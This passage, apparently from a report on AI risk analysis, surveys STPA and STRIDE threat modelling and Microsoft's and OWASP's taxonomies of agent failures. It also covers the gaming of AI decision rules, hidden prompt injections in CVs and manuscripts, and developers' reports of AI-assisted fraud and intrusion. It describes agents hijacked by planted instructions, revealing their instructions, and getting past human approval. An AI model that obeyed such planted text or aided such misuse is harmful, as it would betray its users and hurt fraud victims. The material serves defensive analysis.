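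The four steps still applied, but each needed changes. The list of losses had to include privacy, creativity and diversity as well as life and money. The researchers drew the system boundary around the work of building and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. They also found that a component's place in the control diagram can change. A doctor who is free to ignore the sepsis alert controls what happens next, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alert in effect controls the doctor. Whether a command was unsafe often depended more on such arrangements than on its exact timing. The researchers also added a type of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the model does, but the safeguards stay the same.

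In the storyboard case, the analysis identified 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the models into a product and 9 in an artist's use of it. Many in the first two groups were coordination failures that no test of the finished model would show, such as one team sending its content filter requirements too late for another team to use them. Similarly, the sepsis alert could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misread it or trusted it too much.

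There is little evidence so far that PHASE prevents harm. The lead author did all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Students on a graduate course also tried out the guideline. The study does not compare the hazards with harm that later occurred, or test whether a team that used PHASE did better than one that did not. The sepsis model was running only in the background, without doctors acting on it. Rismani and colleagues warn that the result depends on who does the analysis, and suggest using several different analysts and comparing their lists.

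None of the three systems was an agent, but Doshi and colleagues applied the same steps to their calendar agent. They first identified what each person involved values, such as privacy, and then the corresponding loss, such as a leak of private information. From these losses they derived rules that software can check, including one that no email may contain details that are private from its recipient. They then built a formal model of the agent and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result depends on every piece of data carrying a correct privacy label, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a running agent.

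### Starting from the attacker

STPA's four questions don't cover motive. A refund to the wrong person is unsafe whether a software bug or a thief causes it. The team doesn't have to guess at motives, but the analysis leaves out who might try to steal, what access they have and what they would do after a first refusal. Security specialists begin with those questions and record the answers as a threat model. One entry for the shop might be a stranger who has no account, can post product reviews and wants cash. Another might be an employee who can edit the refund rules.

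Several techniques help fill in a threat model. An *attack tree* puts the attacker's aim at the top, with the ways of achieving it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives and others are needed together. For example, to collect the refund on somebody else's order, a thief needs both the details of the order and an account to receive the money, so blocking either one prevents the theft. A *misuse case* is a short story about someone doing what the designers do not want, written in the same form as the designers' stories about ordinary customers. It can describe gaming or an attack as well as misuse. *MITRE ATLAS* is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, arranged by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gaining access or taking data out.

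*STRIDE* is a list of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. The table applies it to the refund command.

| Threat | "Issue a refund" |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A stranger claims to be the buyer |
| Tampering: altering data | Someone changes the return status that the assistant relies on |
| Repudiation: denying an action | An employee denies having approved a large refund, and no record settles the matter |
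| Information disclosure | Replies to refund requests reveal whether an order exists and where it went |
| Denial of service | A flood of false requests buries the honest ones that need an employee |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | A customer gets the assistant to exceed the limit that only the manager may lift |

The harms in STRIDE's repudiation, disclosure and denial-of-service rows can occur without a wrong refund. For example, somebody could use refund requests to learn where a person lives, even if the assistant correctly refused every one. Analysing the refund command alone would not have revealed this problem, because the STPA table treats a correct refusal as safe. The team had listed privacy among its losses, so it might have found the problem by analysing a different command, such as "answer a question about an order". STRIDE, however, has no obvious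 place for an honest customer who asks twice and gets two refunds. A shop whose assistant can pay out money therefore has good reason to use both methods.

*ThreMoLIA* (2025), which proposes a threat modelling method for applications that contain a language model, warns that ordinary software security practice is likely to overlook threats specific to such models. For example, an engineer used to conventional software might check a product review for hidden code but not for instructions planted for the language model. Even a rough threat model can help. The paper cites researchers who used an improvised one to attack an application built on ChatGPT.

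*LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to several systems built on language models and scores each threat separately for each system. One threat is token wasting, in which an attacker makes a model use computing that someone else pays for. Its severity score was higher in a scenario where the attacker needed no special privileges than in one where the attacker needed high privileges. The shop's scores would probably change too if it opened the assistant to people who have not logged in.

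### Microsoft's taxonomy and the OWASP list

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's own systems by attacking them, used FMEA to produce the 2025 *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*. According to Microsoft, the team analysed existing agents and ones it expected to see. It started from failures in its own tests, had other parts of the company review the list, and then interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy labels a failure "novel" if it occurs only in agents, and "existing" if it also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents. The novel failures include some in the messages that agents send one another. This weakens the objection to FMEA, since the method can evidently find failures between components if the team treats the connections as things that can fail.

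Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives three reasons for the second version besides the spread of open-source agent software. First, agents that operate a computer through its screen had come into ordinary use. Second, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the standard way to connect models to tools, and 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software were published in 2025. Third, a year of adversarial testing had confirmed some of the first version's predictions and disproved others, though the announcement does not specify which.

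OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, had released its own list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of the entries to real incidents or known exploits. The table sets Microsoft's seven new categories beside the closest OWASP entries, though the matches are approximate.

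| New Microsoft category | What happens | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin or tool description from outside contains instructions that change what the agent does | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task turn the agent towards a different goal | Agent goal hijack |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims permissions it lacks, and the coordinating agent does not check | Identity and privilege abuse; insecure inter-agent communication |
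| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | No separate entry |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a long session biases later steps | Memory and context poisoning |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A malicious tool server exploits the trust built into the protocol, for example to override another server | Tool misuse and exploitation; agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
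| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or what triggers human approval | No separate entry |

OWASP's remaining entries cover unexpected code execution, cascading failures, the exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents that drift beyond their intended scope. The two lists agree on many points, but they are not independent. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that Pete Bryan, who led the work on Microsoft's first taxonomy, also sat on OWASP's expert review board. Microsoft's taxonomy also refers to earlier OWASP work.

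Several of Microsoft's test results involve sequences of steps, which a worksheet that treats failures one at a time handles badly. In session context contamination, neither the planted material nor any later step looks clearly wrong by itself. Detecting it requires examining the whole session, and most of the systems tested could not do this. Many of the most damaging attacks began with the agent disclosing how it worked, often just because the testers asked. The testers exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other failure. Microsoft reports frequencies only in words such as "high", without the number of systems or attempts, so a team cannot use them to estimate how often its own agent would fail.

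### When a catalogue becomes a checklist

Microsoft describes the second version as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each category, a team should ask whether the failure can occur in its system, under what conditions, and which safeguard would prevent or reveal it. However, the same announcement calls the seven new categories "mandatory" for testers, and OWASP launched its list with a scheme that offers recognition and certification. Both steps will probably get more organisations to test for known attacks, which is useful, but they also give busy teams a reason not to test for anything else.

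A team that stops there can miss failures peculiar to its own system. The double refund fits none of OWASP's ten entries well, because it depends on how one shop updates its order records. Catalogues also rely heavily on past incidents and tests, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that learning from failures does not necessarily help with something that has never happened. A team may also tick "goal hijack" after installing a filter that nobody has tested. A safer approach is to analyse the system first and then use the catalogue to look for omissions.

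### Analyses drafted by language models

These methods take a lot of time, so researchers have tried using language models to write the first draft. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical faults of tools that do this for STPA. These tools cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, write requirements too vague to test, and keep no record of how they reached a result. The researchers' own tool addresses one kind of omission by creating four slots for every command, one for each way it could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. But the model also drafts the control diagram, and a command missing from the diagram gets no slots. If the shop's diagram left out the order record, the tool could easily miss the overnight delay that causes double refunds.

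Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles appeared in the result. Two strong models together recovered 18 of the 21 principles about writing an analysis and all eight about running the tool, such as keeping an audit log. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The count relies on matching word patterns, so it shows that the analysis mentioned a subject but not that it was right about it. An earlier, more impressive result disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

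Language models have also made mistakes with STRIDE. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on classifying threats to 5G mobile networks, and the highest accuracy was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 gave fewer false positives than Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro but missed more of the categories that applied. A missed category can do more damage than a false one, because the team may leave out a safeguard it needs. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations, including models adapted to telecommunications or security. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough for reliable threat modelling. Newer models have overtaken those in the 2025 test, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. Both studies measured how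 well models sort threats into categories, which is a different skill from noticing a threat that nobody has listed.

*ThreatForest* (2026) comes closer to that harder task. Its agents read a system's code and draft attack trees for it. To keep out invented threats, the tool ties the analysis to evidence in the code, rejects threats that refer to nonexistent components, and has a human expert flag false alarms. These checks remove bad entries but cannot add threats the model missed. A panel of language models produced the paper's scores, and the paper acknowledges that the panel may share the drafting model's blind spots. A machine draft is therefore most useful as a second list, which the human team reads only after writing its own.

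## How do users game AI systems to get what they want?

A threat model lists the people who might exploit a system. Those who game it are mostly ordinary users who want a loan, an interview or a refund. A team can predict much of what they will do by comparing how much they would gain from a better decision with how hard it is to get one.

### When faking pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this comparison as a game with two moves. An organisation publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person sees the rule and can then change his or her features from x to x′. A rational person makes the change if

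gain from the better decision > cost of moving from x to x′

For example, a school might favour applicants whose parents own many books, because studies link books at home to success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 70 on an assessment marked by software. A place is worth 10 units of effort to each applicant, and faking each point takes 1 unit. An applicant with a true score of 62 spends 8 units to reach 70 and gains 2 overall. An applicant with a true score of 58 would need to spend 12, so she doesn't bother. Everyone above 60 gets in. If the college expects this, it can raise the pass mark to 80.

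| True score | Pass mark of 70 | Pass mark of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Fails; faking would cost 15 | Fails; faking would cost 25 |
| 65 | Fakes 5 points and passes | Fails; faking would cost 15 |
| 72 | Passes honestly | Fakes 8 points and passes |
| 85 | Passes honestly | Passes honestly |

The higher mark restores the selection the college wanted, except that an applicant on exactly 70 only breaks even by faking. But applicants who score 70 to 79 deserve a place and now have to fake to get one. The applicant with 72 has to fake 8 more points, and if she refuses, she fails.

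Raising the pass mark also works only if everyone can fake points equally easily. A skilled faker who needs half the usual effort per point can add almost 20 points, so he passes with a true score of 61. Someone who needs twice the usual effort must have a true score above 75, so no single pass mark is right for both. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) make a similar point about predictions in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Predictions become less accurate because some people game better than others. If everyone were equally good at gaming, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount and the predictions would stay accurate, although people would still waste effort.

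Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost is a simple difference between two prices, such as the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. They proved that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. An organisation also has to work out the costs, which it can seldom look up.

### Gaming and real improvement

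Some people respond to a rule by becoming better qualified. If a college publishes its syllabus, some applicants will study and their true scores will rise. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models improvement and faking together. In its example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential that nobody can forge, at a cost of 0.6, or overstate her assets, at a cost of 0.2. The loan is worth 1 to her and getting caught is worth −1, so a faker who gets caught ends up 2 worse off than one who succeeds.

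If the lender detects 5% of fakes, overstating assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3. The credential costs 0.6, so the applicant fakes. If the lender detects 40%, the expected cost of faking rises to 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, and she earns the credential instead. The higher detection rate alone changes her choice, with no change to the scoring rule.

Publishing a rule therefore encourages applicants to do whatever most easily satisfies it. If they don't know that credentials and assets count, they have no reason to earn a credential or invent assets. An organisation that publishes its rule without checking applicants' claims should expect more faking than studying wherever faking is easier.

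### The Kenya experiment

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested the theory on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that imitated Kenya's "digital credit" lenders, which decide how much to lend people based on how they use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app instead paid cash rewards of up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week.

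In the control weeks, the app recorded how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, it paid them to change one behaviour, for example by giving them 12 shillings for every incoming call. Payment had 49 times as strong an effect on the number of texts people sent as on the number of people they called during working hours. The researchers used these responses to estimate what it costs to manipulate each behaviour.

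In the last stage, the app offered participants money if it "guesses you are a high-income earner" or guesses that they have some other characteristic. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard prediction rule or to a "strategy-robust" one that accounted for gaming. They also varied whether people could see the rule. An online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) gives an example of a disclosed rule: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts you send, minus 1 for every 10 texts you send or receive in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls you make. Participants who saw the rule also got a calculator to try out different numbers.

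The robust rule rests on a simple formula:

change in behaviour = reward per action ÷ cost of manipulation

The standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With an estimated cost figure of 0.035 for texts, the formula predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which gives a predicted drop of about three. It also counted evening texts instead of incoming ones, because evening texts are harder to manipulate.

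The researchers measured how far each rule's payments typically were from what people's real characteristics warranted. Across all the characteristics, the standard rule's error was $3.78 when the rule was secret and $4.64 when it was disclosed, an increase of 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was $4.13, 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage when both rules were disclosed was 5% and not statistically significant, so the finding depends on pooling several characteristics.

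This is good evidence that ordinary people game a rule once they understand it and that a designer can plan for this, but it is weaker evidence about commercial lending. Phone habits explained only about 3% of the differences in income, the rules used at most three behaviours, and each challenge lasted less than a week. A borrower who needs a large loan has more reason to experiment and more time to do it. People's skill at gaming the rules also varied widely, as in the college example. Those at the 90th percentile found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

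### Hidden text in CVs and research papers

One easy way for job applicants to try to sway AI screening is to add text to their CVs that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for such text in 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text consisted of keywords, such as lists of skills, and contained no commands.

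Zhang and colleagues call both kinds prompt injection, but hidden keywords are closer to gaming, since they contain no command. The trick is also older than screening by language models. In the collection with the earliest CVs, hidden text appeared in 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs from 2019 to 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 1%. Manual checks suggested that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false alarms, often caused by decorative text or fragments of watermarks. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 CVs that their detectors had cleared, but a sample that small could easily contain none even if 1% of the cleared CVs had it. These figures count attempts and don't show how many applicants got an interview this way.

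Defences against hidden commands do little to stop applicants from hiding keywords in their CVs. Two general-purpose detectors of prompt injection caught only 7% and 5% of the confirmed cases. *ResumeShield* (2026) proposes keeping applicants' text separate from the model's instructions, and tests this on synthetic CVs. This should help against a hidden command to approve the candidate, but a hidden list of skills would still reach the model as part of the CV, where skills are normally listed.

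Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv in July 2025, with instructions ranging from simple requests for a positive review to detailed evaluation frameworks. The method is a form of attack, although the aim of getting a better review is typical of gaming. The paper rejects the excuse that the instructions were traps for reviewers who improperly used AI, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap would need only a harmless instruction, such as a request to include an odd word in the review.

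The eighteen known cases do not establish how common hidden instructions are, partly because authors can remove them before publication. Publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use AI. Elsevier forbids it, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it. The rules for authors are becoming clearer in at least one place. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that the 2026 policy of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, treats hidden instructions as research misconduct.

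### Faked photographs

Generative AI also makes it cheaper to fake evidence. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) lists transactions that rely on a picture instead of the thing itself, including expense claims with photographed receipts and insurance claims with photographs of damage. By the arithmetic of the college example, halving the cost of faking doubles how far a person can profitably exaggerate. Submitting a forged photograph is fraud as well as gaming, though Hardt and colleagues would not call it gaming because they reserve the word for methods that break no rules.

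It is hard to say how common such fakes are. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) reports that the insurer Aviva detected a record 18,400-plus suspect claims, worth £233 million, in 2025. But that total covers suspect claims of every kind and includes brands Aviva had acquired from Direct Line. The Association of British Insurers' figure of more than £1.16 billion in detected fraud, quoted in Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*, also doesn't separate out AI-related fraud. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026) traced nine widely quoted statistics on the subject and listed four figures it could not verify. VentaVid is a vendor, but its caution about these statistics is sensible.

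An honest customer may have to disprove a fake. SAS's *The new face of insurance fraud* describes an Airbnb guest who got a bill for over £12,000 after a stay in New York. She argued that the host had altered photographs showing a stained mattress and a damaged coffee table. Airbnb found that she was right, apologised and refunded nearly £4,300.

### Prices, promises and recommendations

Someone haggling with a chatbot can try again by sending another message. A British customer spent an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. If £8,000 was the price before the discount, the customer could have saved about £6,400.

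The Air Canada passenger, by contrast, believed a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Holding companies to their chatbots' promises protects people like him, but it also increases the reward for tricking a chatbot into making a promise. A company can't always tell the two groups apart afterwards, because an innocent question and a calculated one can produce the same wrong answer.

Sellers have a similar motive to influence what AI assistants recommend. Björkegren and colleagues note that companies already spend many millions of dollars a year altering their websites to rank higher in search engines. Companies could benefit from doing the same for an assistant that reads web pages before suggesting a hotel. A hotel might make a real improvement, such as renovating its rooms, or publish clearer facts about them, which helps everyone. It might also post fake praise, which is gaming, or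 hide a command to the assistant in its web page, which is indirect prompt injection.

Invented praise is hard to filter by wording alone, so it helps to look for features that a spammer needs to keep. Hardt and colleagues tried this on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malicious software defeats the purpose of sending it. Their classifier used estimates of how much spammers would lose by changing each feature. It did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimates were partly wrong. The data were real, but the spammers' reactions came from a model, so this is weaker evidence than the Kenya experiment.

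### What the remedies cost honest users

Relying on *features that are hard or expensive to fake* makes gaming less attractive. In Kenya, for example, people found it harder to change how much their texting varied from day to day than to change how much they texted. But dropping every feature that is easy to fake throws away information, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that this hurts honest applicants. A lender that ignores reported assets turns away people who really have them. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, dropping the most manipulable features sometimes left nothing that predicted the outcome well enough to use. Reducing a feature's weight, as their robust rule does, loses less information. Relying on features that are expensive to fake can also be unfair. If an employer trusts only an expensive certificate, skilled applicants who can't afford it lose out.

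*Random audits* let an organisation keep a useful feature that is easy to fake. In the loan example, the credential costs 0.4 more than overstating assets, and a faker who gets caught loses 2. Detecting 20% of fakes removes the gain from faking, because the expected loss (0.2 × 2 = 0.4) then equals the saving. Further checks cost money and lead to more false accusations without deterring this applicant more. When applicants differ in how much they fear getting caught, the best level of checking still leaves some faking, so remaining fakes don't necessarily mean the audits have failed.

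In theory, catching 10% of fakes deters people as well as catching 20% if those caught lose twice as much. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organisation will prefer fewer checks and harsher penalties if it does not bear the harm of false accusations. Society does better with more checks and milder penalties. At Zhang and colleagues' rates for hidden text in CVs, an employer that receives 100,000 CVs would flag about 1,000, and about 140 of those would come from people who had done nothing worse than use an unusual template. Those people could miss out on a job if the employer rejected flagged CVs automatically, but would lose only a few minutes if it asked for a plain-text copy instead.

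*Secrecy* worked fairly well in Kenya, at least for a week at a time. When people could not see the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. But a determined opponent may still work out the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from knowing what would improve their chances, or whether the lender has made a mistake about them.

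*Retraining* the model on recent data corrects for old tricks, but people then respond to the new rule. In simulations of the Kenyan rules, repeated retraining came close to the robust method after about four rounds and then got worse. For predictions of intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining at all. Retraining may also change the scores of honest people who have done nothing differently. For instance, if enough applicants falsely list a programming language, a retrained model may give less credit to those who know it.

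These four remedies leave the reward for gaming in place. With chatbots, an organisation can remove much of it by *keeping binding decisions out of the conversation*, as the British business did when its ordering system rejected the invented coupon code. This remedy is less useful for loans and job applications, where people want to change the model's score itself. It also makes honest customers with unusual but fair requests wait for an employee, and a customer who was promised a discount that the checkout refuses has still been misled. The shop can avoid misleading customers about prices by having its assistant show them directly from the ordering system instead of letting the model generate them.

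## Who uses AI systems to do harm, and how can that be foreseen?

Gaming mostly harms the organisation that runs the system, but misuse usually harms other people. A fraudster can use an AI system to write love letters to strangers, a pupil can use one to make a sexual image of a classmate, a thief can use one to search a company's network, and a propagandist can use one to invent journalists. These people don't announce their plans, so an organisation has to infer them from what others have already done with similar systems.

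### From easy fakes to automated work

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of the people involved needed little technical skill because they used features open to anyone. Imitating real people was among the most common tactics, and the usual aims were to sway opinion, defraud someone or make money.

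AI developers now publish threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned and what the account holders were doing. The account holders' aims in the 2026 reports are largely familiar, but they use AI for much more of the work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real. About three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Claude, Anthropic's language model. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, using more than 4,700 personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out. Doing this by hand would take about 280 people, each writing one message a minute for ten hours a day. The studio still hired people for live video calls, which Claude could not make.

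Other frauds combine AI with more manual work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men on to workers, who used ChatGPT to draft messages demanding ever larger payments. A different group posed as lawyers who could recover money for people already defrauded, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers one network that ran romance, investment, gambling and fake police schemes at the same time. Some users in that network wrote about workers' debts, fines and attempts to escape, so some of the people typing the messages may also be victims.

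Breaking into computers now takes less skill. Anthropic found a lone political activist, several criminals and a state spy each running campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled people. The operators chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen, while AI agents did much of the work in between. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, relays a case in which attackers went from one compromised cloud system to mass theft of login details in under six hours. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that orchestration (roughly, how an attacker combines and directs AI tools) now distinguishes dangerous attackers from minor ones better than technical skill does.

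Influence campaigns have changed less. According to Mitchell, Google found that AI had made them more productive at translating text and inventing personas but had not produced a major advance. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 false headlines, and Anthropic found no evidence that the headlines reached a wider audience. OpenAI saw some posts get tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some accounts posting them were more popular.

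Campaigns can reach more people when they borrow someone else's audience or reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The Russian operators set up a research centre and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know who they were working for. An organisation trying to predict a campaign's reach should therefore ask what audience the operators already have, or could get by deception, before it considers how good the text is.

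### Building a misuse profile

A misuse profile uses such cases to describe who might misuse a particular product and how. The analyst begins with what the product can do, looks for cases involving the same ability in any industry, and answers seven questions about each likely misuse. Suppose a small firm runs a photo-editing service. Customers upload a picture and type the change they want, and a free trial requires only an email address. The entries below are illustrative, though the right-hand column draws on OpenAI's scam cases, which included forged passports and a fake lawyer's membership card.

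| Question | Sexual image of a classmate | Forged papers for a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the actor? | A pupil acting alone | A worker in an organised network |
| What is the aim? | To humiliate her or amuse friends | To make an invented lawyer or investment look genuine |
| What access does the actor have? | The free trial, and her photographs on social media | Bought or stolen accounts, and victims found through advertisements |
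| How much skill does it take? | Typing one sentence | Very little |
| What does the system add? | A realistic picture from someone who could not have made one | Faster and cheaper forgeries |
| On what scale? | A few images, which may spread through a school | Hundreds of targets at a time |
| Who is hurt? | The classmate | People who pay, and perhaps the worker |

The left-hand column shows why the analyst should begin with the product. Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of harm, including fraud, surveillance, weapons and intrusion, but not sexual images or harassment. This is unsurprising, since Claude does not generate images. But a photo-editing firm that copied Anthropic's list would leave out the misuse it has most reason to expect.

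Criminals can use AI systems through stolen accounts, even when a firm checks its own customers carefully. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into companies and stole the keys that let software use a paid AI service. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Mitchell reports that the average price of stolen AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026.

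The hardest question is what the system adds. Anthropic calls this uplift and judges it by speed, scale and depth, where depth is how far into a task the system can take someone. Uplift should be measured against what the particular actor would do without the system. A skilled photo editor could have faked the classmate's picture twenty years ago, but the pupil could not, so the service gives him the whole ability. The scam network could already pay a forger, so the service saves it money and time, which matters if it needs a new document for every victim.

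A profile can also help the firm predict misuse that has not happened yet. One clue is the work that criminals still pay people to do. The dating studio needed gig workers for video calls, so a company that sells realistic live video avatars should expect customers like that studio. A change to the product can also help one kind of user much more than another. If the photo service lets other software send it requests automatically, the pupil gains almost nothing, but the scam network can produce thousands of forgeries.

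The profile should separate what the analyst knows from what they have guessed. The number of targets in the right-hand column comes from messages written by scammers, but the pupil's motive is a guess. A school counsellor could probably guess it more accurately.

### How far to trust the records

Anthropic states that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They also leave out any misuse it couldn't find. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI's investigation of the network that ran several kinds of fraud began with a lead from WhatsApp. People who hide their purpose well are less likely to appear in published cases than the scam workers OpenAI caught, who gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

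Developers cannot monitor models that run on other people's computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished platform runs on a local model. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's design work with Claude but did not stop the platform. The dating studio divided its work among models from several companies, so each company saw only part of the fraud.

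Journalists are also more likely to cover a famous victim or a large company than a pupil whose school handles the case privately, and a collection built from English-language news can easily miss a scam conducted in Indonesian. The 2024 study has these biases because it relied on media reports. Combining news with developers' reports helps, but neither source covers harm that victims keep quiet about.

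A count of bans, like Meta's count of takeovers, can't be converted to a rate without the number of users. It also depends on how much misuse the provider detects. If a provider bans 400 accounts one year and 800 the next, misuse may not have increased, because the provider may have caught a quarter of offenders in the first year and half in the second. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts used AI for offensive tooling, such as writing malware. That percentage covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how many of its users write malware.

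The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people using them. The man in Bangladesh had 29 accounts, while a single account in one of Anthropic's biology cases served more than a dozen customers of a reseller.

Figures for the damage are even less reliable. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network targeting Indonesian men may have taken thousands of dollars a day, but it says it cannot verify this, and the workers may have exaggerated to please their supervisors. A company in Istanbul that sold a service for manipulating Malaysian elections had a dashboard showing millions of views, but the company's own software produced the numbers, and it had a reason to inflate them because customers were paying for large ones.

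The developers also have interests of their own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes a campaign against OpenAI, although the company found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts. Anthropic's report accuses competitors of copying its models. Google sells security services, and its analyst John Hultquist's remark, quoted by ITPro, that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI" is an assumption rather than a count. These interests don't make the individual cases false, and outsiders have confirmed parts of some. Microsoft separately described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to Russian spies, and the FBI had warned about the fake lawyers. An Associated Press and *Frontline* investigation, published in ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), found that American technology plays a key role in industrialising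 fraud.

The records are therefore good evidence that a misuse is possible and that somebody wanted to try it, but not of how common it is. The photo-editing firm would learn more about frequency by reviewing a random sample of its own requests, including those its filters let through.

### Who should answer for misuse?

Even if a misuse is reasonably foreseeable in the AI Act's sense, people disagree about who should answer for it. One side holds that the organisation offering the system should, because it chose the features, decided who could sign up and earns money from the use, while the classmate in the photograph agreed to nothing and could do little to protect herself. Providers can also see patterns that victims can't. Anthropic, itself a provider, writes that providers gain a view of threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". On this view, a firm that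 has written a misuse profile, or could have written one in an afternoon, can hardly claim that it didn't expect the misuse.

Others reply that nobody can prevent every harmful use of a general tool, because the same request can serve good and bad purposes. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get around European trade controls, and Anthropic notes that each request, such as one for a price quotation, looked ordinary. In its harder biology cases, researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, which could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It concludes that when intent is hidden, a filter cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. Stricter filters would also block honest scientists.

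A model's refusal may not stop a determined user. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person later asked it to edit documents which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because a refusal can make harm slower or more expensive even if it doesn't prevent it. In one of the biology cases, filters on Anthropic's stronger models left a researcher working on bird flu with its weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates gave limited help. The estimate is the company's own, but it is plausible because the researcher used the models mainly for clerical work on data and planning.

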